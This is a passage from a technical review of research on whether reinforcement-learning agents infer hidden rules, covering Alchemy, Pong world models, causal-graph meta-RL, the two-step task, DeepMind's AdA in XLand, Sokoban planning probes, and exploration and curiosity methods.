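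Another possibility is that the models learned too little about the ball. It takes up very few pixels, so a model can lose track of it with hardly any increase in its average error. The researchers added a penalty for errors in the ball's part of the image:

ball error = sum of squared errors over the ball's pixels / number of ball pixels

Dividing by the number of pixels stops the ball's small size from making the penalty negligible. The researchers trained models with and without the penalty on the same recorded play, then trained the same kind of policy in each model. The penalty raised the average real score by 5.8 to 12 points for four of the five designs. STORM stayed at −21, probably because its main fault was responding poorly to actions. DIAMOND had the best score, which was still only −1.0.

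In Alchemy, too, an extra prediction task aimed at the relevant objects helped V-MPO a great deal. But in Pong the penalty improved a model of the game, and the researchers had to specify that the ball mattered. The method has no obvious equivalent for a rule, because a rule does not occupy any part of the image.

These experiments undermine the argument that an agent must understand the game because it contains a model of it. A model that works only near the agent's usual play could contain the same shortcut of relying on the opponent's paddle, since the paddle and the ball move together there too. The experiments do not show whether world-model agents use this shortcut.

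### One fixed game and rules that change

Training on a single version of Pong doesn't reward an agent for learning which features of the game could be different. In the Bayesian terms used for meta-training, the prior P(θ) puts all its weight on one value of θ, so there is nothing to infer. An agent that watches the ball earns almost the same reward as one that watches the opponent's paddle, so training barely favours either. Similarly, agents in the two-armed task could earn identical rewards with different beliefs about the arms.

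Alchemy is different because its chemistry changes in every episode. V-MPO trained for millions of episodes in which it could have discovered this and gained many points, but it failed to work out the rules. A drop in score on an altered Atari game shows instead that a policy for one set of rules depended on features that those rules don't require.

An agent can have either weakness without the other. Alchemy's random heuristic uses only the value markers, so it would score just as well if the potion colours had different effects, but it never infers a chemistry. An agent that inferred chemistries perfectly might still fail if the potions appeared in six colours it had never seen.

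Training on many versions of a game would bring the two problems closer together. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues point out that their suite can vary both rules and appearance during training. For some changes, one fixed policy would be enough. An agent that watches the ball can return it without knowing whether the opponent is normal, lazy or invisible. But if an object is a bonus in some episodes and a penalty in others, and looks the same in both, no fixed response is right every time. The agent has to touch the object once, remember what happened and act accordingly for the rest of the episode.

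## Agents that did learn hidden structure from reward

Some trained agents adapt to rules that change from episode to episode, with no more help than V-MPO had when it failed in Alchemy. So reward alone can sometimes teach a network to infer hidden rules. What such an agent has learned is often less clear, because several kinds of policy can perform better as an episode goes on.

### Causal graphs and a quiz

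Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents a new causal graph in every episode. A causal graph is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. These graphs had five nodes, and each possible arrow had a weight of 1, −1 or 0 (no arrow). A node's value was the weighted sum of its causes' values plus a little random noise:

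xᵢ = Σ wⱼᵢ xⱼ + noise

Five nodes make ten pairs, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible graphs. One node without causes was always hidden, and the agent saw the values of the other four.

Each episode had five steps. In the first four, the information phase, the agent collected data about the graph. In the last, the quiz phase, the program set a random visible node to −5 and indicated which one. The agent then picked a node and received that node's value as reward. A random pick earns −1.25 on average, and an agent that only avoids the node at −5 earns about 0. A learner with no memory earned 0.08. To do better, an agent has to know what the altered node affects.

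Correlations can mislead an agent. Suppose node A raises B and lowers C. If B happens to be −5, A is probably low too, about −2.5 on average, so C should be about 2.5. But if the program forces B to −5, A doesn't change and C stays near 0. An agent that relied on correlations would overrate C and sometimes pick it over a node that B affects.

The data available in the information phase depended on the condition:

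- In the observational condition, the agent saw only what the undisturbed graph produces. In the most informative version, it chose a node and saw a sample in which that node happened to equal 5.
- In the interventional condition, its choice forced the node to 5, which cut the node off from its causes.
- In the counterfactual condition, the agent intervened in the same way, but the quiz concerned the previous step. The agent had to pick the node that would have been highest if the program had altered a different node while the random noise stayed the same.

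The agents were LSTMs with 192 memory units, trained by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agents on 408 graphs, none of which had appeared in training, even with the nodes numbered differently.

An associative baseline made the best choices that correlations alone allow. It knew every correlation in the graph exactly, while the observational agent had four samples, but the agent still earned significantly more reward. The agent did better only in episodes where the altered node had a cause, which is where forcing a value and observing it have different implications.

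In the other conditions, too, the gains came mainly in particular cases. The interventional agent did only marginally better than the observational one overall, but clearly better when a hidden node influenced both the altered node and another one, a case that observation alone often can't resolve. The counterfactual agent beat the interventional one only when several nodes tied for the highest expected value and the noise determined which was best. In all three conditions, agents that chose their own data beat agents that received data about random nodes. The researchers also ran optimal programs with the true graph to find the highest possible scores, but they base their case for causal reasoning on the gains in particular cases.

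The agent may have achieved the interventional result by remembering effects, without learning the graph. The effects are linear, so forcing a node to −5 moves the others by the exact opposite of forcing it to 5. An agent could force each visible node to 5 once, then answer the quiz by picking whichever node was lowest when it forced the quiz node. This rule can't explain the observational result, because on passively observed samples it would at best reproduce the associative baseline's choices.

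To avoid loops, the researchers allowed arrows only from earlier nodes to later ones in a fixed order, which may have made the observational task easier. If the network received the nodes in that order, it could have learned that altering a node never changes an earlier one. That would still be structure learning, but it is easier than working out from data which of two variables is the cause.

### Choices that look like planning

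The two-step task is more ambiguous. In the version in Wang and colleagues' 2016 study of meta-RL, each first choice leads to its usual state with probability 0.75 and to the other state with probability 0.25. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better state changes between episodes, but the transition probabilities never change. When an unlikely transition led to a reward, the trained agent tended to switch its first choice, as a planner would.

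Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents that make such choices without planning. One of them, the reward-as-cue agent, chooses based on the last trial's state and outcome. It takes the first action after a reward in the first state or no reward in the second, and the second action otherwise. In the version with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this strategy would select the better action 90% of the time from the second trial on. It would earn an average of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66 per trial, compared with 0.50 for choosing randomly and 0.70 for always knowing the better state.

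Another simulated agent, the latent-state agent, continually updates its estimate of the probability that each state gives more reward, and uses a fixed rule to turn that belief into an action. It collected about as much reward as a planner. Because it infers the latent state but never looks ahead, it shows that an agent can learn the hidden structure of the two-step task without planning. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task can produce the planner's pattern, and wrote that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

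Akam and colleagues also found that a learner that ignores transitions can show part of the planner's pattern in a simplified version of the task. When such a learner already prefers the better action, it tends to repeat that action, which also produces more rewards after common transitions. Together these create a correlation that looks like an effect of the transitions. Researchers can remove it by controlling for whether each choice was the better one.

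Other methods separate the remaining candidates. Only the most recent trial affects the reward-as-cue agent, whereas earlier trials have a fading influence on the planner and the latent-state agent. Fitting a model of each strategy to the choices can distinguish the planner from the latent-state agent. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* changes the task by occasionally swapping the common and rare transitions. A fixed habit then stops working, because a reward in a given state no longer always favours the same first action.

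The original task also gave agents little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner received a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman also found no benefit from planning. Wang and colleagues modified their version of the task to make planning more useful, and they used the task again in a 2018 study. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites that study as an example of the task's use and refers readers to the warning by Akam and colleagues.

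Another experiment from the 2016 study is better evidence that the agent inferred a hidden state. The payoffs of two arms changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the agent was not told which kind it was in. A good player gives recent results more weight when payoffs change quickly. The researchers fitted a standard learning rule to the agent's choices and found a higher learning rate in the fast-changing episodes. When they applied the same analysis to a learner with a fixed rate, they recovered that rate, so the method did not create the difference.

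### Hidden rules in a 3D world

These tasks are tiny compared with Alchemy's 3D game. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, learned to adapt in a much richer setting. XLand 2.0 is a 3D world in which each task has its own goal, layout and "production rules". One such rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Alchemy inspired these rules. A task can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent may have to discover which objects to combine and which combinations destroy something it needs.

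AdA trained on episodes of one to six trials of the same task, with each trial lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but AdA kept its memory. The developers then froze the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks. On over 80% of them, it did better when given more trials. On another 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA and human players improved at similar rates, although the humans reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

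The developers also varied parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

- **Task pool:** Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million. The difference was greater for the larger of two networks.
- **Curriculum:** Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to learn much from. One method kept only tasks on which the agent's results differed suitably from those of a policy that does nothing. Another kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room for improvement. Both did far better than random selection.
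- **Memory:** A plain recurrent network adapted poorly. When the developers let it look back at stored activations, it recovered most of the transformer's advantage. Longer memory also helped.
- **Scale:** Larger transformers adapted better, up to the largest tested, which had 265 million parameters. But without a teacher, that network did much worse than one with 23 million. It needed kickstarting from the smaller network for its first four billion steps.

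The developers trained each variant only once, though they report little variation between runs. As well as maximising reward, AdA's network had to learn to predict its rewards, future returns and actions up to four steps ahead, but not the hidden rules or the objects in view.

AdA's improvement is not direct evidence that it inferred those rules. In Alchemy, only knowledge of the chemistry is useful in later trials, but in XLand every trial of a task starts from the same state except for the direction the agent faces. AdA could therefore improve by remembering what it did on a successful trial and repeating it faster. Moving the objects between trials while keeping the rules would help test whether AdA had learned them, because an agent that had learned a rule could still apply it.

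### Other ways to adapt within an episode

Researchers often call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning, because the frozen network improves using a record of its recent experience. The network may do this with a general method of learning by trial and error that doesn't rely on regularities shared by the tasks, and so is useful even when one task reveals nothing about the next. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that a simplified transformer can carry out two standard methods of this kind, SARSA and actor-critic. When they trained transformers to imitate a teacher on randomly generated tasks, the networks learned the predicted weights and did well on new random tasks.

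It is less clear what ordinary training produces. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies why standard reinforcement learning can produce a network that behaves like a learning algorithm. *One for All* (2026) says there is only a limited understanding of how and why transformers generalise across tasks.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need memory at all, because the current state already reveals the hidden rule. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measured how often this happens. They defined predictive headroom as the information that a hidden parameter θ adds about the next state s′, for someone who already knows the current state s and the action a:

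headroom = I(θ; s′ | s, a)

In one of their grid worlds, a hidden wind pushes the agent towards certain walls. When the researchers compared the winds across all interior squares, weighted equally, knowing the wind was worth 0.871 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On the squares a randomly moving agent visited, it was worth only 0.077 nats. Part of the drop came from walls that block the wind, but most came from the agent's position already indicating the wind, since an agent in the downwind corner has probably been blown there. When the researchers moved the agent to a random position every two steps, the value of knowing the wind rose to 0.723 nats.

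In another world, where the hidden parameter was the chance that an action fails, the headroom was only 0.055, mainly because the settings had similar effects to begin with. Smirnov and colleagues studied only one-step predictions in three simple worlds, under random actions. Even so, their results show that varying a hidden parameter between episodes doesn't guarantee that a task tests inference. Alchemy provides new stones and potions in each trial, which removes the visible results of earlier moves, somewhat as the random repositioning does.

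### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Because the same behaviour can have many explanations, some researchers have looked inside the networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban can show whether training on reward alone teaches a network to foresee the effects of its actions and choose accordingly, but it doesn't test latent-state inference, because the whole board is visible and the rules never change.

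The agent was a recurrent network that performed three rounds of computation before each move and was trained model-free for 250 million steps. Bush and colleagues guessed that it might represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. To check, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations (unlike performance probes, which test behaviour). Each linear probe received only the 32 activations in one layer that correspond to a single square.

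The classifiers predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar classifiers given the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes appeared to grow from both ends. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, as expected if the network uses the extra time to improve a plan.

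Decoding a plan this way doesn't show that the agent uses it. Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks can contain information about the right decision. The problem is the same as in the causal graphs. The board influences both the agent's activations and its moves, so the two would be correlated even if the activations had no effect on the moves. To test this, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the moves change.

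Bush and colleagues did this in specially designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the agent took the short route. The researchers then altered the activations g at certain squares by adding the vector w that a classifier had learned for a particular prediction:

g′ = g + w

The researchers added the vector for "never", meaning that the agent or box would not pass that way, along the short route. They added the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

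| Layer changed | Agent's route, learned vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, learned vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent still had to finish the puzzle, which a merely disrupted network would rarely do. Random vectors worked surprisingly often for the agent's own route, and their success varied greatly between vectors. Almost any disturbance may therefore sometimes divert the agent in those levels. The results for boxes in the third layer are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

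Interventions also have limits. The added vectors may create activations that never occur in normal play, and a vector that steers the agent doesn't explain how the network chooses between routes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) addressed the second problem by examining the weights of a similar Sokoban network. They found that some weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. The network uses these weights to extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route develop.

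The network's design probably made this easier, since its layers are laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. In Alchemy, researchers changed V-MPO's inputs and training but not its activations, so there is no comparable evidence about what the agent's memory contained or how it used that memory.

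### Why some agents succeed and others fail

The causal graphs, Alchemy and XLand differ in several ways that might explain the results.

| | Causal graphs | Alchemy | XLand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden rules | 59,049 graphs | 167,424 chemistries | 25 billion tasks, built from 500,000 games and 50,000 layouts |
| Training | 10 million steps, in batches of 1,024 environments | 20 billion steps | 100 billion steps |
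| Curriculum | None | One fixed chemistry first (3D only) | Tasks near the limit of the agent's ability |
| What a simple policy earns | About 0, by avoiding the altered node | About half the ideal observer's score | Varies by task |

The number of possible rule sets poorly explains why agents learn the hidden structure of some tasks but not others. Dasgupta and colleagues repeated their experiment with six-node graphs, of which there are about 14 million, or 86 times the number of chemistries in Alchemy. Agents given more informative data still earned more, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. In the tile game, agents failed to exploit rules that had only three basic forms. How easily an agent can connect an action with its effect may matter more. In the causal graphs, each action always refers to the same node, and the next observation shows all the visible effects. In symbolic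 Alchemy, the same action can refer to a different potion in each trial. In a direct test of this difference, a smaller Alchemy agent scored far higher when it could choose potions by colour.

A need for active experimentation doesn't explain the difference either. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* found that agents trained on reward alone struggled in difficult tasks that required seeking information, whereas agents with added prediction modules succeeded. But the causal-graph agents learned from reward to choose informative data, and V-MPO's moves in Alchemy revealed a lot about the chemistry.

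Curriculum, memory and network size all clearly affected performance within XLand. They may explain V-MPO's failure, but this is conjecture, because AdA differed from V-MPO in all three at once, as well as in its tasks and training method. The causal-graph agents succeeded with a small recurrent network and no curriculum, so none of these advantages is always necessary. The preliminary training for 3D Alchemy was also a different kind of curriculum, because it used a single fixed chemistry, which gave the agent no reason to infer anything. A curriculum that began with a few chemistries and gradually added more would be a fairer test.

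More varied training is not always better. *Vintix II* (2026) reports that an earlier agent trained across many domains adapted well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. The new version, trained with a different method, did substantially better on unseen tasks. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) varied task diversity under controlled conditions and reports that more diversity improved transfer between sets of tasks, but agents trained on highly diverse tasks then had more difficulty learning a series of new sets.

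Researchers have also tested whether it helps to reward an agent for using what it learned earlier. *LatentGym* (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on tasks with a shared hidden structure, either as single tasks or in sequences, with rewards for results over the whole sequence. Sequence training raised the reward on the final task by an average of 55% over single-task training. This incentive could be relevant to 3D Alchemy, where V-MPO had almost no reason to learn for the next trial, but it explains less in the symbolic game.

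Luck in training can also matter. In another experiment from their 2016 study, Wang and colleagues showed agents two unfamiliar images, one of which earned a reward throughout the episode. Successful agents chose correctly from the second trial on, even with images they had never seen in training. But with the best settings, only 43% of training runs of one design and 26% of another reached this level. The networks in each group differed only in their random starting point, so a failed run doesn't show that a design can't learn the structure.

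The strength of the available heuristic may be the most important difference, but it is also the least tested. A causal-graph agent must learn something about the graph to score above roughly 0, whereas an Alchemy agent can score well without knowing anything about the chemistry. None of these studies varied how well the heuristic scores while keeping the hidden rules the same. Providing fewer potions in each Alchemy trial would test this, because random use would then rarely finish a stone, while a player who knew the chemistry often still could. If V-MPO then began to infer the chemistry, the strong heuristic would be a likely cause of its original failure.

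## Training networks to predict Alchemy instead of only to score

A strong heuristic is one obstacle to learning hidden rules, and another is that information brings no reward until the agent can use it. An agent trained on reward alone has to learn both how to gather evidence and how to act on it, and each skill may raise its score only once it has the other. Several groups have therefore trained networks to predict what happens in Alchemy, so that the networks learn from every move, whether or not it leads to points.

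### When a test pays

Suppose a test costs 2 points, and its result is worth 10 points to an agent that uses it. If the agent tests in a fraction t of episodes and uses the result a fraction u of the time, its average gain per episode is:

gain = t × (10u − 2)

Testing raises the agent's score only if u, the rate at which it uses what it finds, is above 20%. An untrained agent rarely uses what it finds, so testing lowers its score and training teaches it to stop testing. An agent that rarely tests also gains little from learning to use the results. Raising u by 0.1 adds t points per episode, where t is the fraction of episodes in which the agent tests. That is half a point if it tests in half of its episodes, but only a hundredth of a point if it tests in 1% of them.

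Whether the agent gets stuck depends on which habit changes faster. If training adjusts t and u at equal rates, each in proportion to its effect on the gain, an agent that starts with u at zero escapes only if it begins by testing in more than 20% of episodes. If it tests less than that, it stops testing before it has learned to use the results.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their example is a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot can't learn to cook until it finds the ingredients, but it has no reason to look for them until it can cook with them. In their set-up, the exploration episode doesn't count towards the score, so the agent can run tests without losing points. Learning can still be slow, because an informative move looks useless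 until the agent learns to act on what it reveals.

Their method, DREAM, trains the two skills separately. Every training task has an ID number, which the program turns into a code z. One policy receives z and learns to act on it, so it can learn to use information before the agent has learned to explore. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes details that this policy doesn't need. A second policy explores, and its reward at each step is the improvement in a prediction of z:

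exploration reward = log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before the step) − c

Here q is the probability that a separate network, the decoder, assigns to the correct code, and c is a small penalty per step. A new task has no useful ID, so the decoder estimates z from what the explorer found.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM in a grid world where coloured buses go to different places in each task. DREAM learned to try the useful buses, or to visit a map if there was one. Two methods that used reward to train exploration and task execution together did no better than an agent that never explores. DREAM's advantage depends partly on task IDs, which an agent trained only on reward doesn't have. However, one of the two unsuccessful methods also received these IDs.

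An agent may not explore at all if testing its options loses points. Norman and Clune (2023) showed this in *First-Explore, then Exploit* with a bandit problem. One arm always gives 0.5 points. The others give 0 on average, but the best of them usually gives more than 0.5, so an agent with 100 pulls should search for it. They trained agents with RL², the basic form of meta-RL. These agents averaged 56.1 points, and in four of the five training runs they pulled only the safe arm and scored exactly 50.

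Norman and Clune's method trains one policy to explore and another to collect reward, and combines them only after training. It scored 127.7, slightly more than Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, which scored 123.3. When the safe arm gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, RL² did well, even though the change only removed reward from the task. This is good evidence that the need to give up reward while exploring had held RL² back, rather than the difficulty of finding and remembering the best arm.

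An agent trained on reward alone can avoid this trap. In the 2016 experiment with eleven arms, such an agent learned to pull the informative arm first. But in a similar task in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, only the agents with prediction modules succeeded. In those agents, prediction alone trains the part of the network that summarises the past, while reward alone trains the part that chooses actions. The summary can therefore become informative before the agent has learned to use it.

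### Why the trap doesn't explain V-MPO's failure

In Alchemy, an agent has to use potions to earn points, and Wang and colleagues found that the moves V-MPO made while doing this also revealed the chemistry. In the toy example's terms, t was already high, so any improvement in u should have raised the score at once. Too little testing therefore can't explain the failure by itself.

The difficulty must have been learning to use the evidence. In the symbolic game, the numbered slots may have caused a similar problem by requiring skills that raise the score only when combined. Training on prediction makes it easier to learn such skills one at a time, because the network is corrected for each wrong prediction, whatever the agent does next. Predicting simple features of the scene was enough to bring V-MPO close to the ideal observer. Other researchers have trained networks to predict the potions'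 effects.

### A learned model with tree search

Pinon and colleagues separated learning the rules from acting on them. They recorded a million episodes of symbolic Alchemy in which a program chose every action at random. They trained a network to predict each new observation and reward from everything earlier in the episode. The network never received a description of the chemistry, and its training did not reward high scores. V-MPO trained on at least 100 times as many episodes.

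The network is a three-layer transformer. It treats each feature as a set of categories and predicts the parts of an observation one after another, taking the earlier parts into account. This helps when an untried potion could have several effects. Suppose a potion will either make a stone large or turn it blue, with equal odds. A network that predicted size and colour independently would give a probability of one quarter to both changes and one quarter to neither, even though exactly one of them will happen. When Pinon and colleagues removed this dependence on earlier parts, the predictions got worse.

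To choose an action, the agent runs a tree search in which the trained model stands in for the game. The search grows by expansions, each of which has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows promising actions until it reaches one it hasn't tried.
2. The model generates three possible results of that action, and the search merges any that are identical.
3. The search uses the predicted rewards to update its estimates for all the actions that led there.

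An action's priority in the first step combines its estimated value with a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried:

priority(a) = Q(a) + (C / 40) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average return found so far after action a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all 40 actions. C increases slowly with N.

The model's forecasts also depend on the simulated moves and their results. If a green potion turns a stone blue in one branch of the search, later forecasts on that branch are based on green potions having that effect. The search can therefore estimate the value of a test in much the same way as the ideal observer does, using samples instead of exact probabilities, so the agent doesn't need to learn from reward that evidence is useful.

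The table shows the results for six sizes of search, all with the same trained model.

| Expansions per action | Episode score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 | −48% |
| 500 | 161.8 | 12% |
| 1,250 | 207.1 | 44% |
| 2,500 | 220.5 | 54% |
| 5,000 | 229.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 251.5 | 76% |

With 100 expansions, the agent scored 66 points less than the random heuristic, although its model was good enough to support a score of 251.5. An agent with a low score may therefore know the rules but plan badly.

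The small search probably failed because it couldn't look far enough ahead. If it spread 100 expansions evenly, it would try each of the 40 actions only two or three times, while using two potions and then depositing the stone is one of up to 64,000 three-action sequences. The search also assigns no value to anything beyond the tree it has built, so it gives no credit for a stone one potion away from +15 until it has simulated both the potion and the deposit.

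Poor planning is a less likely explanation for V-MPO's low score, because a copy of V-MPO that received the chemistry played almost as well as the ideal observer. But the share of the gap closed may be an unreliable measure of knowledge, since here it ranged from −48% to 76% with no change in what the model had learned.

The high score is more informative, because an agent could hardly reach 251.5 without predicting the potions' effects well. The score is still 33 points below the ideal observer's, and errors in either the model or the search could explain the gap. Pinon and colleagues tuned the search for 1,250 expansions, so the settings may not suit searches of other sizes. Sampling three results per action may also give misleading estimates, however large the tree. Running the same search with the ideal observer's beliefs in place of the model would show how much of the gap comes from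 the search.

The researchers also replaced the transformer with a GRU, a type of recurrent network. The prediction loss from uncertainty about the chemistry was 0.066 for the transformer and 0.11 for the GRU. The transformer may have done better because it can look back at an earlier use of the same colour. But V-MPO also had a transformer, with twice as many layers, so the architecture isn't enough without suitable training.

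The improvement over V-MPO can't be attributed to prediction alone, because Pinon and colleagues also changed the training data, the encoding of the observations and the amount of computation before each action. With 1,250 tree-search expansions, an episode takes about 43 seconds on one graphics card. Adding feature prediction to V-MPO was a more controlled comparison, because the agent still chose its actions in the same way. The tree-search result still shows that a network can learn the chemistry from random play in the standard symbolic game, despite the game's numbered slots.

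### Inferring the effect of a missing potion

Saha and colleagues tested a transformer with questions that depend on particular regularities in Alchemy. A score or an average prediction error doesn't show which of these regularities a network has learned. The network, which has about two million parameters, reads a list of examples from one chemistry, each giving a stone, a potion and the stone that results. The list ends with a stone and a potion, and the network has to choose the result from 108 conceivable stones. The researchers used 1,571 chemistries, all with complete cubes, and kept a tenth for testing.

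In the main experiment, the list omits every example involving one pair of potions, and the question is about a potion from that pair. The remaining 16 examples describe two opposite faces of the cube but nothing that connects them, so the network has to infer how the faces line up.

Suppose the green potion turns purple stones blue, the turquoise potion makes round stones pointy, and the missing potions are yellow and orange. The question is what yellow does to a small, purple, round stone. In the examples, green and turquoise change this stone, while red and pink don't. On the opposite face of the cube, the only stone that the same two potions change is the large, purple, round one. Yellow moves stones straight across the cube, so it must turn the small stone into this large one.

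This reasoning depends on the rule that each colour acts along parallel edges. It doesn't require knowing that yellow and orange are opposites, since the list omits both and the question always involves a potion that works. So success would not show that the network had learned the regularity V-MPO failed to use in the model comparison.

Saha and colleagues broke the network's accuracy into three parts:

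P(correct) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A means the answer is one of the eight stones in the current chemistry, B means it is on the correct face, and C means it is exactly right. In the successful runs, the network learned to meet these conditions at different times. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

- **Epochs 20 to 100:** The network learned to choose one of the eight stones in the current chemistry.
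- **Epochs 100 to 240:** When its answer was on the correct face, it was increasingly likely to be the right stone. But the network still chose the correct face only about half the time or less.
- **Epochs 220 to 320:** It learned to choose the correct face and so solved the task.

The network learned to find the right stone on a face before it could find the right face because it was relying on the stones' values. For example, a +15 stone's only neighbours are the three +1 stones, so the answer to a question about it must be one of those three. Two of them are on the same face as the +15 stone, and the third, which is the right answer, is on the opposite face. A network that picks among the three at random will usually choose the wrong face, but whenever it chooses the correct face, it also has the right stone.

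Guesses of this kind would be right about 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking any of the eight stones at random. The values leave three candidates for stones worth +15 or −3 and four for the other six stones, and the guess is a random pick among them. The network could therefore improve considerably without learning anything about what the missing potion does. Such guesses use a real regularity in the stones' values but ignore the potion's colour.

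To check this explanation, the researchers hid the stones' values from trained networks by replacing them with an "unknown" marker, setting their internal representation to zero, or preventing the network from attending to them. Hiding every value reduced accuracy to below 10%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network's answer must include the resulting stone's value. With all the values hidden, even a perfect reasoner would have to guess it and could be right only about three eighths of the time.

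Hiding only the value of the stone in the question is a fairer test, because the network can find the same stone in the examples and read its value there. Accuracy rose above 40% but never reached 100%, so the trained network depended on that value. The later stages also reversed order, with the correct face now coming before the exact stone. This supports the researchers' explanation, but the networks were never trained on hidden values, so the unfamiliar input may account for some of the errors.

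Saha and colleagues trained 54 networks on this task with different settings and random starting points. All 54 reached the first two stages, but only about 7% reached the final stage within 1,000 epochs. Their detailed analysis covers the runs that succeeded earliest, so it shows that a small transformer can infer a missing potion's effect, but not that training on prediction reliably produces this ability.

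### Combining steps and taking them apart

Playing Alchemy well also requires predicting what several potions will do in sequence. In another experiment, which they call composition, Saha and colleagues gave the network all 24 single-potion examples for a chemistry and asked it to predict the result of two to five potions. In decomposition, the network sees only the combined results of several potions and has to infer what one potion does alone.

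Longer sequences considerably delayed the learning of decomposition but did not noticeably slow the learning of composition. The table shows the percentage of training runs that reached the final stage.

| Potions in a sequence | Composition | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 3 | 48% | 44% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 13% |

Every decomposition run succeeded when the examples had two potions, so decomposition is not always harder than composition. The difference appears as the sequences get longer, but the comparison is imperfect because the decomposition task then also has more examples. Its input grows from 581 to 3,605 tokens (the units of text the network reads), while the composition input stays at about 270.

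A complete cube may also make it unusually easy to combine the effects of several potions. Each potion that works moves a stone to a fixed end of one axis, so the final corner depends only on the last potion used on each axis. A network could use this rule to answer a five-potion question without working out where the stone is after each potion. The rule can fail when edges are missing, because a potion may then have no effect. The experiments therefore don't show that the network can plan a route around a missing edge, as an Alchemy player sometimes must.

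An ordinary player sees the result of each potion separately, so it rarely has to work out the individual effects of several potions from their combined result. But learning from reward poses a somewhat similar problem, since the player gets points only when it deposits a stone, often after several potions. This might help explain why networks learn the rules better from prediction than from reward, though the comparison is loose because the value marker gives the player feedback after every potion.

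Saha and colleagues changed much more than the training signal. Their network never chooses an action, and the researchers select examples that contain everything needed for the answer. The input also names each potion's colour, which removes the problem of numbered slots. Their results show that learning can be partial, since a network's accuracy can rise well above chance while its predictions still don't take into account what the potion does.

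### Rewarding an agent for information

A trained predictor can also help an agent decide what to try. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), the agent's reward depends on how much its experiments improve a network's predictions. Older versions of this idea had to retrain the predictor after each observation, which is slow. Elmoznino and colleagues instead used a transformer with frozen weights that improves its predictions in context by reading the results so far.

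The simplest reward of this kind is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the result. On average, it has two parts:

expected surprise = information gained about the hidden rules + unavoidable randomness

If a potion has two equally likely effects, seeing the result gives one bit of surprise and one bit of information about the potion. But if a stone turns into any of the 108 possible stones at random, every test gives about 6.8 bits of surprise and no information about the potions. An agent that seeks surprise will keep testing that stone.

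To avoid this, Elmoznino and colleagues proposed a reward based on how much a result helps with later predictions. For each later result s′, they compare the forecast made with the current result s in the history and the forecast made with s hidden:

reward for s = Σ [log P(s′ | history) − log P(s′ | history with s hidden)]

A random result doesn't help to predict anything else, so it earns nothing on average.

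The researchers tested these rewards in a simplified form of Alchemy. At each of five steps, the agent could choose any stone and any potion and observe the result, with no points to earn. They then measured how well the predictor forecast ten other moves from the same chemistry. In the ordinary game, both surprise and the new reward worked well. In a second version, where one type of stone always gave a random result, agents rewarded for surprise learned less than agents that chose at random, and the new reward gave the best results.

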